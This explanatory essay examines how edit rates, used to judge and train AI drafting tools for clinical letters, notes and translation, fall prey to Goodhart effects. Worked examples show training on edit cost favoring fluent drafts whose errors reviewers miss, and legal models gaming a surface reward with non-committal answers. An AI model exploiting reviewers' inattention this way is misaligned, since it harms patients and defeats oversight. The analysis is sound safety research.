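# Goodhart Effects of Using Edit Rates to Judge and Train AI Drafting Tools

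## What an edit rate measures and how it becomes a target

AI drafting tools write the first version of a document for a person to check and change. People use them for clinical notes, replies to patients, police reports, translations and computer code. The software can store the draft beside the version the person signs, sends or keeps, and count the differences with almost no effort. The edit rate is the amount of change relative to length. Vendors and researchers use it as a proxy for quality, reasoning that a good draft needs little fixing.

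However, a draft may go uncorrected either because it is right or because the reviewer, the person responsible for checking it, does not notice its errors. The edit rate is low in both cases. This is only a measurement flaw while people just monitor the rate, but it can start to shape the drafts once a company bases decisions on the rate or trains a model on it.

### One letter, from draft to signature

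Rattananan (2025), in *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters*, had ChatGPT write 50 referral letters, ten for each of five common complaints, including tremor. Suppose a family physician uses AI to draft a 200-word letter referring a patient with a tremor to a neurologist. She corrects "once" to "twice" in the dosing of a drug, replaces "shaking" with "tremor", and deletes the closing sentence, "Thank you for your help with this patient." These edits change ten words, an edit rate of 5%, but only the one-word change to the dosing corrects a mistake.

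The draft also places the tremor in the left hand instead of the right and leaves out that the patient's father had Parkinson's disease. The physician misses both mistakes and signs. They are now retained errors, which are mistakes in the draft that remain in the final text after review. A more careful colleague would have replaced "left" and added a five-word sentence about the father, while a colleague in a hurry might have signed without reading.

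| Who reviews the same draft | Words changed | Edit rate | Retained errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who signs unread | 0 | 0% | 3 |
| The physician | 10 | 5% | 2 |
| Careful colleague | 16 | 8% | 0 |

The edit rate therefore measures the draft and the reviewer together, and in this case the best reviewer makes the tool look worst.

The same records give two related figures, the unedited share and the acceptance rate. If the clinic sends 100 AI-drafted letters in a month and 30 go out exactly as drafted, the unedited share is 30%. The acceptance rate applies to tools that offer text piece by piece. If the program suggests four optional sentences and the physician accepts one, her acceptance rate is 25%.

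An edit rate depends on how edits are counted. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) aligned drafts and final notes word by word and found 1,804 changes in 314 note sections: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compute Levenshtein distance over the word fragments that language models process. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A vendor that counted each replacement as a deletion plus an insertion would report 6% for the physician's letter instead of 5%.

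None of these counts includes the detection probability, the chance that a reviewer notices a given error. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) came close to observing one in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. They had six emergency physicians edit the same 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in. A single error is a weak basis for an estimate, but it shows that one reviewer may edit out an error that another leaves in.

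The number of errors a reviewer catches also depends on effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI drafts with planted errors by looking up single lines of a company's statement. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test involved no human reviewers, so the percentages do not carry over to physicians.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-drafted legal documents, points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing on the page shows that a precedent is missing, so finding it means redoing the work. The missing mention of the father's Parkinson's disease is an omission of this kind. Human review is still useful. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically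 significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### From watching the number to training on it

A hospital may only want to monitor how well a tool is working. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The project team analyzed a vendor-reported percentage of edited content alongside the physicians' assessments of 356 notes. Used this way, the edit rate does not affect the next draft, and the physicians' assessments provide a second source of evidence.

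The edit rate becomes a product goal when a vendor's staff compare several prompts, templates or underlying models and keep the version with the fewest edits. The selection pressure is still modest, since there may be only a few candidates and people wrote each of them, but it accumulates if the staff repeat the comparison every month.

Training the model on edits selects much more strongly. A training program makes a very large number of small adjustments to the model's weights, favoring whatever improves the score, including habits of phrasing that no employee would have thought to try. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue more generally that the danger depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

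Developers can use edits in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model a request and an example answer, then adjust the weights to make that answer more probable. The example here is the final text, so the model is trained to imitate the signed letter, including its mention of the wrong hand.

A preference pair consists of two texts for the same task, one marked as better. Every edited draft yields a pair in which the final text is marked as better, and training makes the model favor that text over the draft. Misra and colleagues note that pairs are useful even when users improve a draft only partway, as they often do, because the final text has to be better than the draft but not necessarily good.

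In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own drafts instead of copying example text. Each draft receives a score, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. With edit data, the score can be a penalty for the edit cost, which is how much the user changes a draft (zero if the user leaves it alone). Waiting for a person to edit every practice draft would be slow, so developers can train a second model to predict the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating reinforcement learning from human feedback as fine-tuning with a different formula. The model learns from its own current output, which can drift away from anything the original reviewers saw.

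### What an edit shows, and what its absence shows

All of these uses rest on the inferences that an edit shows a fault in the draft and that the absence of edits shows there was none. Misra and colleagues state the first explicitly, attributing edits to deficiencies in the response and more edits to greater deficiency. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), whose experimental setup they build on, treats edit distance as a measure of the user's effort. Both readings are reasonable for a writing assistant learning one person's style, because the user's satisfaction is the goal. But the neurologist who receives a referral letter needs it to name the correct hand, whether or not the physician was satisfied with the draft.

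The first inference fails when people edit for taste. Guo and colleagues sorted 713 edited passages by content. Most changes were clinical, with 40.0% involving tests, procedures or orders and 30.3% involving symptoms, while 7.2% swapped everyday words for jargon or the reverse and 4.5% altered abbreviations. The large share of clinical edits seems to support the inference, but only weakly, because many of them added detail that a specialty expects, and the researchers did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct.

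Song and colleagues had independent physicians rate the untouched drafts and the edited notes without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the drafts scored slightly higher for correctness (4.45 against 4.38) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23), while the edited notes scored higher for conciseness (4.23 against 3.98). When the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case, only the difference in conciseness remained, which suggests that much of the benefit of editing was brevity.

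The second inference fails when errors go unnoticed, and errors in drafts are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, verified at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 drafts from three commercial scribes, including physical examinations written into the notes of telephone calls. They audited drafts rather than signed notes, so the figure does not measure how many errors survive review. They also cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians flagged 6.2%. Part of that gap may reflect a stricter standard rather than better detection.

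*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 overall for the comparison drafts, so a clinician's choice to use a draft was some indication of its quality. But the errors in the used drafts tended to be subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient when to seek urgent care.

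When the edit rate is only observed, the two failures partly cancel, because edits of taste raise it and missed errors lower it. They have very different effects when a model is trained to lower the rate. A model that adapts to the physician's taste will write "tremor" and drop the thank-you, which is harmless and easy to see. Training also tends to remove errors that the physician notices and corrects, but it has no pressure to remove those that go unnoticed. Phrasing that makes errors harder to spot even lowers the edit rate, just as getting the facts right does. The tool could avoid the correction of "left hand" by correctly writing "right hand", or by writing "tremor of the hand" and leaving the neurologist to find out which.

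Reviewers may add to the problem by checking less when they expect few defects. In *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of drafts were defective, but an AI reviewer told that the rate was 3% made about seven fewer look-ups per draft. If physicians respond the same way to a tool known for needing few edits, they become less likely to catch defects, and the edit rate improves again with no change in the drafts.

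### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The best-known wording of this principle comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

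Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In practice, the relationship may weaken well before it collapses. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a vendor tries ten prompts, each in a different clinic for a week, and keeps the one with the lowest edit rate. The winner probably writes better letters than average, but it probably also had easy patients or a hurried physician, an advantage it won't have at the next clinic. If the noise is well-behaved, the vendor still does better than by choosing at random, but less well than expected from the edit rate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this improvement depends on how the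 noise is distributed. If extreme gaps between proxy and goal are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, edit rates between 5% and 20% might track accuracy quite well, while letters with a rate near zero might mostly be too vague to correct. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a request. Two appear 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy would look reliable in ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but training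 hard for the highest score leads to the third answer, which is the least acceptable.

The causal variant occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long, and selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. With referral letters, short drafts might instead be the ones that need fewer edits, because simple cases produce letters that are both short and accurate. A vendor could then lower the edit rate by shortening every letter, without making the letters more accurate. A cruder intervention would be to require two extra clicks before the physician can change the text.

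Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. If a clinic manager treats heavy editing as a sign of slow work, physicians have a reason to leave drafts alone. If a contract pays the vendor for a low edit rate, the vendor has a reason to prefer drafts that discourage correction. The model could in principle be the second party. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

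When training leads a model to raise its score through behavior its designers did not want, researchers usually call this reward hacking. The model need not intend to deceive. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a higher score goes with better work early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the score.

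*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the pattern in a model that answers legal questions. After training on a reward for surface features of its answers, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to conclusions. It scored higher without becoming more accurate. The paper also proves that if a reward depends only on surface features and does not penalize abstaining, the best strategy is to give a non-committal answer. Nobody edited drafts in that experiment, so it applies to edit-trained tools only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close wherever reviewers correct false statements more reliably than they fill in missing ones, because the model is then penalized less for being non-committal than for guessing wrong.

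## How reviewer edits become training data

Edits are appealing training data because they cost almost nothing to collect. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to say which of two answers they prefer, and then to check their work. A physician who corrects a drafted letter supplies a similar comparison as part of her job. Misra and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) add that users' edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problem. Edits are also plentiful. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to notes that one commercial AI scribe had drafted for 30,000 patient visits.

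Some evidence suggests that models learn more from edits than from ordinary comparisons. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) trained one model to summarize Reddit posts using simulated edits and another using comparisons between pairs of its own answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the edit-trained model to the original model 67% of the time, and the comparison-trained model to the original 56% of the time. This is probably because an editor can supply text the model would rarely have written. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) also found that preference pairs made from small, targeted revisions beat ordinary comparisons. But each revision addressed a single highlighted passage, which implies a closer reading than a busy physician gives a routine letter.

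The argument based on the user's stake in the draft is weaker for a referral letter than for a personal email, because a mistake in the letter mostly harms the neurologist and the patient.

### Three objectives from one record

In the setup of Misra and colleagues, every use of a drafting tool leaves a record with four parts:

- x, the context: the request and whatever documents the model had to work from
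- y, the draft
- y′, the final text
- c, the edit cost, which is the distance between y and y′

If the reviewer changes nothing, y′ is the same as y. The model gives each possible draft a probability, π(y | x), and training changes these probabilities from the original model's values, π₀(y | x).

Reviewers' edits also vary by chance. Misra and colleagues write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a reviewer who receives draft y turns it into text y′. This probability depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice mistakes. If four in five reviewers overlook a mistake in an otherwise acceptable draft, the probability under q that the draft comes back unchanged is 80%. The expected edit cost of a draft, c(x, y), is the average edit cost over all the texts reviewers might return, weighted by q.

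Each of the three ways of training on edits has its own formula. Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, maximizes the average of

log π(y′ | x)

For preference pairs, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate scoring model. It maximizes the average of

log σ( β · [ log π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x) − log π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] )

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with larger numbers giving larger values. The expression in square brackets measures how far the new model has shifted from the original model toward the final text and away from the draft.

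Reinforcement learning on the edit cost minimizes the average of

c(x, y) + β · log π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)

The second term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from the original model. Developers commonly add this penalty because models trained without it tend to lose fluency.

This last problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The rest of the formula multiplies each draft's original probability by a factor that shrinks as the draft's expected number of edits grows. With β = 2, two extra expected edits cut a draft's relative probability by a factor of about 2.7. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy affects the result only through the edits reviewers make.

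### What an overlooked error does to each objective

Suppose an AI-drafted letter puts a patient's tremor in the wrong hand, and the physician signs it without editing it. Training a model to imitate the signed letter teaches it to reproduce the mistake along with the rest of the text.

The letter provides no training signal for preference learning. Because y′ and y are identical, the two terms in the bracket cancel whatever the model does. Much the same holds if the physician corrects the dosing but misses the wrong hand. That error then appears in both texts, so the pair provides almost no signal for correcting it.

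When a reviewer misses an error and leaves the letter unedited, cost minimization gives it an edit cost of zero, the best possible score and the same as a flawless letter's. Cost minimization is the only objective that uses edit cost directly, and the only one that rewards a draft for an overlooked error.

### Two drafts and a break-even point

A small example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Misra and colleagues do not discuss a case of this kind. Suppose the original model writes one of two drafts with equal probability.

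Draft A is true but in the wrong style, and every reviewer makes six word edits to fix it. Draft B is fluent but contains one false statement. Fixing that statement takes ten word edits, but a reviewer has only a 0.2 chance of noticing it. The expected number of word edits is therefore 6 for A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for B.

With β = 2, the formula multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((6 − 2)/2), or about 7.4, so B rises from 50% of drafts to 88%. Mean edits per draft fall from 4 to about 2.5, which would look like a clear improvement on a vendor's chart, but the share of drafts with a retained error rises from 40% to 70%.

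The same training helps when reviewers are better. If they notice the false statement with probability 0.9, B leads to 9 edits on average, and the model learns to avoid it.

| Detection probability | Expected edits for B | Share of B after training | Mean edits before and after | Retained errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 4.0, then 2.5 | 40%, then 70% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 50% | 6.0, then 6.0 | 20%, then 20% |
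| 0.9 | 9 | 18% | 7.5, then 6.5 | 5%, then 1.8% |

The break-even detection probability is 0.6, where both drafts average six edits. Below that, training favors the false draft. Training reduces mean edits whether the detection probability is above or below 0.6, so someone who sees only the edit rate cannot tell whether training is removing errors or adding them.

A heavier drift penalty shrinks the effect but doesn't reverse it. With β = 8 and a detection probability of 0.2, B rises to 62% and retained errors to 50%.

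The break-even detection probability in this example is the number of words needed to fix the style divided by the number needed to fix the error. Changing "left" to "right" takes one edit, so a draft with the wrong hand needs at most one edit even if every reviewer catches the error, while the true but clumsy draft needs six. No detection probability is therefore high enough to make training favor the true draft. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, retained errors would rise from 5% to about 9%. Edit distance counts words, but a one-word mistake can matter more to a patient than a badly written paragraph.

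The example is harsh in that the model cannot write a draft that is both true and fluent. Suppose it can, and call such a draft C, with an expected cost of zero. If the original model writes C 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, training on cost raises C to 35%. But B also rises, from 45% to 57%, and retained errors rise from 36% to 46%. Training reduces the share of B only when the original model writes C more than about a fifth of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where fully correct drafts are rare.

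The other two objectives give different results on the original pair of drafts. Suppose reviewers turn every A into C, and turn B into C whenever they notice the false statement. Then 60% of final texts are C and 40% are B. A model that imitated these texts perfectly would write B 40% of the time, down from 50%, and after another round of review 32% of texts would still contain the false statement. Imitation preserves the errors that reviewers miss, but in this example it does not make them more common.

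Preference learning doesn't reward B when reviewers leave it unedited. But it pushes A down five times as often as B, because reviewers always edit A and edit B only a fifth of the time. So at the start of training, B gains on A here too, although both lose ground to C.

### When reviewers relax

So far the detection probability has stayed fixed. It might well fall as drafts start to look cleaner, if people respond like the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, which was less likely to catch defects when told they were rare.

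Suppose the detection probability is 0.9 minus 0.8 times the share of B, falling from 0.9 when every draft is visibly clumsy (A) to 0.1 when every draft is fluent (B). The vendor retrains the model several times, each time measuring drift from the latest version. Starting from equal shares of A and B, with β = 2, retraining produces the following sequence.

| Training rounds | Share of B | Detection probability | Mean edits | Retained errors |
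|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 5.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.40 | 4.8 | 37% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 61% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.13 | 1.5 | 84% |

If detection had stayed at 0.5, retained errors would have risen to 41% after three rounds instead of 84%. The difference comes from the reviewers' declining attention.

The outcome also depends on B's starting share. Under this rule, detection equals the break-even value of 0.6 when B makes up 37.5% of drafts. Above that share, each round makes B more common and reviewers less watchful. Below it, the reverse happens. If B starts at 30%, three rounds reduce it to about 7% and retained errors fall from 10% to 1%. Two clinics could therefore buy the same tool, retrain it in the same way and get opposite results. The straight-line rule is a guess, and real attention may fall more slowly or level off. But a tipping point appears whenever detection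 starts above the break-even value and falls below it as fluent drafts become more common.

### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues prove guarantees for all three objectives. Those for imitation and preference learning rest on an assumption about reviewers that they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The left side is how much more often reviewers change y into y′ than y′ into y. The right side is how much more probable y′ is than y under the cost-minimizing model. Reviewers must therefore tend to move text toward what that model would write, and the two ratios must be equal. A second condition requires reviewers to have at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the most probable text under that model.

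The two-draft example violates both conditions. With a detection probability of 0.2, the right side of the first condition is 7.4 for B against A, so reviewers would have to turn A into B about seven times as often as they turn B into A. But no reviewer turns A into B, because that would mean inserting a false statement. The second condition fails for the same reason, since B is the most probable text under the cost-minimizing model and reviewers of A would need some chance of arriving at it.

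Adding draft C does not help. Reviewers turn B into C a fifth of the time and never turn C back into B, so the left side is infinite, while the right side is finite as long as the cost-minimizing model ever writes B. The equation fails for any correction that people make in only one direction, such as replacing a false statement with a true one. It fits edits of taste much better, as when one physician changes "shaking" to "tremor" and another changes it back.

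The paper gives an example in which the assumption holds, but the example requires users to be rather inconsistent. There is one best text, and all changes cost the same. With two possible texts and γ = 0.5, the user ends up with the better text three times in four, whatever the draft was, so a user given the better text replaces it with the worse one a quarter of the time. The drift penalty can't be chosen freely either, because the equation holds only if β is a little under half the cost of a change.

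If the equation held, reviewers would change individual drafts from the cost-minimizing model, but the mix of final texts would match the mix of drafts. But in the two-draft example, reviewing the trained model's output reduces the share of B from 88% to 70%, and a second independent review would reduce it to 56%. Training on edit cost therefore moves the model toward B even though reviewers move text away from it. The data contain evidence that B is worse, in the fifth of cases where a reviewer noticed, but averaging the edit cost lets the cases where nobody noticed outweigh it.

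Misra and colleagues compare their assumption to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard simplification in preference learning, and leave relaxing their assumptions to future work. The assumption may be accurate enough for a writing assistant that learns one person's taste.

### A weaker assumption about reviewers

Tucker and colleagues make the weaker assumption that an edit improves the text, on average, by some fraction α of the possible improvement. Where a particular edit falls short, a slack term makes up the difference. They prove that a learner's average shortfall from the best possible text is at most the average slack divided by α, plus a term for the learner's own mistakes.

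If a reviewer signs a flawed draft unchanged, the improvement is zero, so the slack must be at least α times the improvement that was available. Dividing that slack by α gives back the full shortfall. For drafts whose errors nobody notices, the theorem therefore limits the shortfall only to its own size. This assumes that quality means accuracy. Tucker and colleagues define quality by a reward known only to the user, and by that standard a draft the user is happy with may have no shortfall.

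Their experiments look more reassuring. They simulated editors with a trained expert model, and in some runs they allowed an edit to be worse than the draft but still labeled it as better. By the end of training, more than 35% of pairs were mislabeled this way on summarization, and more than 45% on a chat-assistant task. The models still learned, and GPT-4 preferred the summarization model to the original at the same rate, to within a tenth of a percentage point, as in the runs that didn't allow worse edits.

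That is good evidence that learning from edits can work despite scattered mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can work despite systematic ones. In these runs, wrong labels came from chance in sampling, so many of them could cancel out over thousands of pairs. When reviewers regularly miss the same type of error, the mistakes do not cancel out, because the edits contain hardly any examples of the correction.

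When the simulated editor could not improve a draft, Tucker and colleagues usually did not update the model. This is a sensible precaution because it means an unedited draft earns no reward. By contrast, companies that train coding assistants on whether users accept and keep their suggestions reward the model when users don't correct it.

### Trade-offs and the ensemble

Under their assumptions, Misra and colleagues find that none of the three objectives is always best. Imitation has an error floor that more data can't remove. The floor depends on how far the original model is from the optimum, and it shrinks as γ approaches 1, the value at which reviewers reach the best text in a single edit. If reviewers fix only part of a draft, imitation trains the model to produce the partly fixed version.

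Preference learning has no such floor, but it needs data that cover the kinds of text the new model might produce. Learning from the amount of editing works best when that amount is simple to predict and the original model already gives the best drafts a fair probability.

The guarantee for cost minimization does not use the balance equation, so it applies to the two-draft example. With enough data, the model will write B about 88% of the time. As a safeguard, the method assigns each draft the highest cost that is still consistent with the records. This protects against unusual drafts that reviewers have seldom seen, which addresses the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. It does not protect against B, because thousands of records would only make the estimate of two edits more certain.

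Because each objective has its own weakness, Misra and colleagues combine them in two ways. An "early ensemble" trains one model on the sum of the imitation and preference objectives. A "late ensemble" trains several models separately and, for each request, picks the one with the lowest average edit cost so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it has tried less often.

They tested these methods on writing emails and summarizing articles. The drafting model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. Each simulated user had a hidden list of style preferences. A "strong" user edited for the whole list, while a "weak" user edited for a few items each time. The training data were 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user. The test used 200 new requests, always with the strong user. The results below are edit distances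 divided by the length of the draft, which can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's data | Summaries, weak user's data | Emails, strong user's data | Emails, weak user's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
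| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked on summaries when the strong user had supplied the edits and barely helped when the weak user had, as the theory predicts. Preference learning did best on emails but made summaries worse than the original model's in one of the two settings. The late ensemble was not the best method in any setting, but it was never far behind. Its worst measured shortfall in any setting was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the early ensemble, a difference well within the variation between runs. The pattern held when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user at test time.

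In initial runs, both preference learning and the early ensemble produced models that repeated text until they hit the length limit. The researchers therefore trimmed long repetitions from every method's output before the simulated user saw it.

They never ran the cost-minimizing objective because they said it was difficult to implement. The behavior in the two-draft example therefore follows from the formula, but this experiment could not have confirmed it or ruled it out. The late ensemble did use edit cost, but choosing among three finished models applies far less optimization pressure than adjusting a model's weights to lower the cost.

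### Learning a user's taste in words

The tasks came from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, which used the same records differently. It aims to describe the user's preferences in words, without changing the model's weights. The general framework is called PRELUDE, and CIPHER is the method that implements it.

After each edit, CIPHER uses a language model to describe the preference behind it in a short phrase, such as a liking for bullet points. It stores the phrase with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their phrases and adds the result to the instructions for the next draft. Here too, making few or no edits counts as confirmation, and CIPHER stores the preference it has just used.

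The researchers tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as both the writer and the simulated user, over 200 rounds per task. CIPHER reduced the total edit cost by 31% in summarization and 73% in email writing, compared with a model that learned nothing. A model given the hidden preferences needed only about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER on both tasks. CIPHER often failed to learn that a user wanted short sentences or a second-person narrative.

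Storing learned preferences as text has an advantage over changing the model's weights, because the user can read and correct them. They could easily spot a rule such as "do not say which hand" in a list of phrases. If the model had learned the same habit through its weights, they could notice it only in the letters it drafts.

Neither this paper nor the one by Misra and colleagues scored factual errors. Both measured success by edit distance, and the simulated users edited for style. In the CIPHER experiments, a first prompt asked GPT-4 whether a summary suited someone who liked a given style. If the answer was no, a second prompt asked for a revision. It included the summary and the style but not the original article, so the simulated user could not check facts at that stage.

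In one published example, the draft is a summary of a jewelry robbery that left the owner's elderly father injured. The simulated user, who wants a story for young children, rewrites it so that the robbers "accidentally hurt" him, though there is nothing in the draft to suggest an accident. A method that learns from edits would treat the revised version as the better text.

In a small test also included in the paper, three people edited 20 texts, some from CIPHER and some from the model that knew the preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 77% of the other model's. But they were told to edit toward a stated style and to leave alone any text that already matched it, so a high unedited share shows that the style was right but not whether the content was.

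So the reductions in editing are real and show that models can learn taste from edits, but they leave open how the same methods affect accuracy in documents where accuracy matters.

### When a correct edit teaches a false habit

Jeong and colleagues come closer to that question with an experiment on imitation in clinical writing. They found that edits can cause a problem even when they are entirely correct, because clinicians often know things the model was never given, such as a result that arrived later or a conversation in the corridor. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in the commercial scribe's records contained at least one clinical change that the model's inputs did not support.

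Suppose the careful colleague editing the referral letter adds that the patient's father had Parkinson's disease, which she knows from treating the family for years. The addition is true and useful, but nothing in the model's context supports it. A model trained to imitate her final text may therefore learn to mention a relative with Parkinson's disease in letters about tremor, whether or not the patient has one.

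Since real clinical edits are private, the researchers simulated them using a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of these edits and judged all of them reasonable.

After training on the edited summaries, the models wrote summaries that shared more clinical terms with the clinicians' own but were less faithful to the records. On one measure of shared terms, the score for Google's Gemma model rose from 0.23 to 0.36. On a five-point accuracy scale, Gemma's score fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Llama's from 2.92 to 1.95 and Qwen's from 3.39 to 1.94. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and, for eight of them, found the summary from the model without this training better supported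 by the records.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to label each edit and undo those the records did not support. Models trained on the filtered texts kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. In nine cases out of ten, the nurse practitioners rated these models' summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's. The labels agreed with clinicians on only about 78% of the edits checked for one of the models, but they were good enough to prevent most of the damage.

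Some of the apparent problem may come from missing data, because the public records probably lack notes that the original clinicians could read, and those notes may have supported some of the edits that look unsupported. The size of the effect could also differ with real edits. GPT-5.5 had a finished summary to work from and instructions to match its content, so it was a far more thorough reviewer than most people and was unlikely to overlook mistakes.

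For the same reason, the experiment does not test what happens to errors that reviewers miss. The filter works by undoing edits, so it can remove a detail that a clinician added without support in the records. But if the clinician leaves a mistaken "left hand" in the draft, the filter has no edit to undo, and the mistake goes into the training text. Catching such mistakes requires checking the text that nobody changed, for example through an audit whose findings count against the model's score.

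## Machine translation: edit distance as a program goal and a basis for pay

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have judged machine translation by how much editing it needs. The number of edits has also had financial consequences. A US military research program used it to decide which teams had met their goals, and some translation agencies use it to set pay for post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft.

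### Counting the fewest possible edits

The military program's measure was human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) defined in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. An editor changes the draft until it is fluent and means the same as a trusted human translation, the reference, making as few changes as possible. Then

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the reference

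A shift moves a run of words to another place in the sentence and counts as one edit, however long the run.

Snover and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times" and the machine translation is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Matching the reference word for word takes one shift, two substitutions and one insertion, which is 4 edits for 13 words, or 31%. But the draft is already fluent and lacks only "American", so an editor following the HTER rules would insert that word and stop, for a score of 1/13, or about 8%.

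HTER therefore leaves out most edits made for taste, which inflate an ordinary edit rate. Like other edit counts, though, it doesn't measure how serious an error is. Writing "confirmed" instead of "denied" would have added no more to the score than leaving out "American".

### The GALE targets

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) adopted HTER for GALE, a program to translate Arabic and Chinese text and speech for military users. IBM, SRI International and BBN Technologies each led one of the program's three teams. According to the Southeast Missourian's *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*, DARPA could drop the worst team each year or shut the program down.

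The targets were accuracy rates, calculated as 100% minus HTER. *Rosetta* (Roukos 2006), a presentation by IBM's team, lists first-year goals of 75% for text and 65% for speech, rising to 95% for both in the fifth year. Later goals also specified how much of the material had to reach the target accuracy. According to Language Log's *HTER* (2008), the second phase required 80% accuracy on 90% of Arabic newswire and 75% accuracy on 90% of Chinese newswire. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* gives the third-year goals for speech as 85% accuracy on 85% of the Arabic and 80% accuracy on 80% of the Mandarin.

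These percentages had some basis in what readers need. Caitlin Christianson, Bonnie Dorr and Joseph Olive describe an experiment behind DARPA's choice of HTER in *Automatic and Manual Metrics for Operational Translation Evaluation*, a workshop volume edited by Miller, Specia and colleagues (2014). They took machine translations with about 45% errors and made randomly chosen corrections in steps of 5%. Experienced users of translated material then said which versions they could work with. They needed 55% accuracy to decide whether a document was relevant, 70% to get the gist and 85% to edit it for publication.

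Because the corrections were random, the errors left at 85% were a fair sample of the errors the machine had made. A team working toward 85% could instead reach that score by fixing the easiest errors, leaving a more harmful mix than the one those users had judged acceptable. That would be an extremal Goodhart effect, and it could happen without anyone trying to game the score.

### How much the editors mattered

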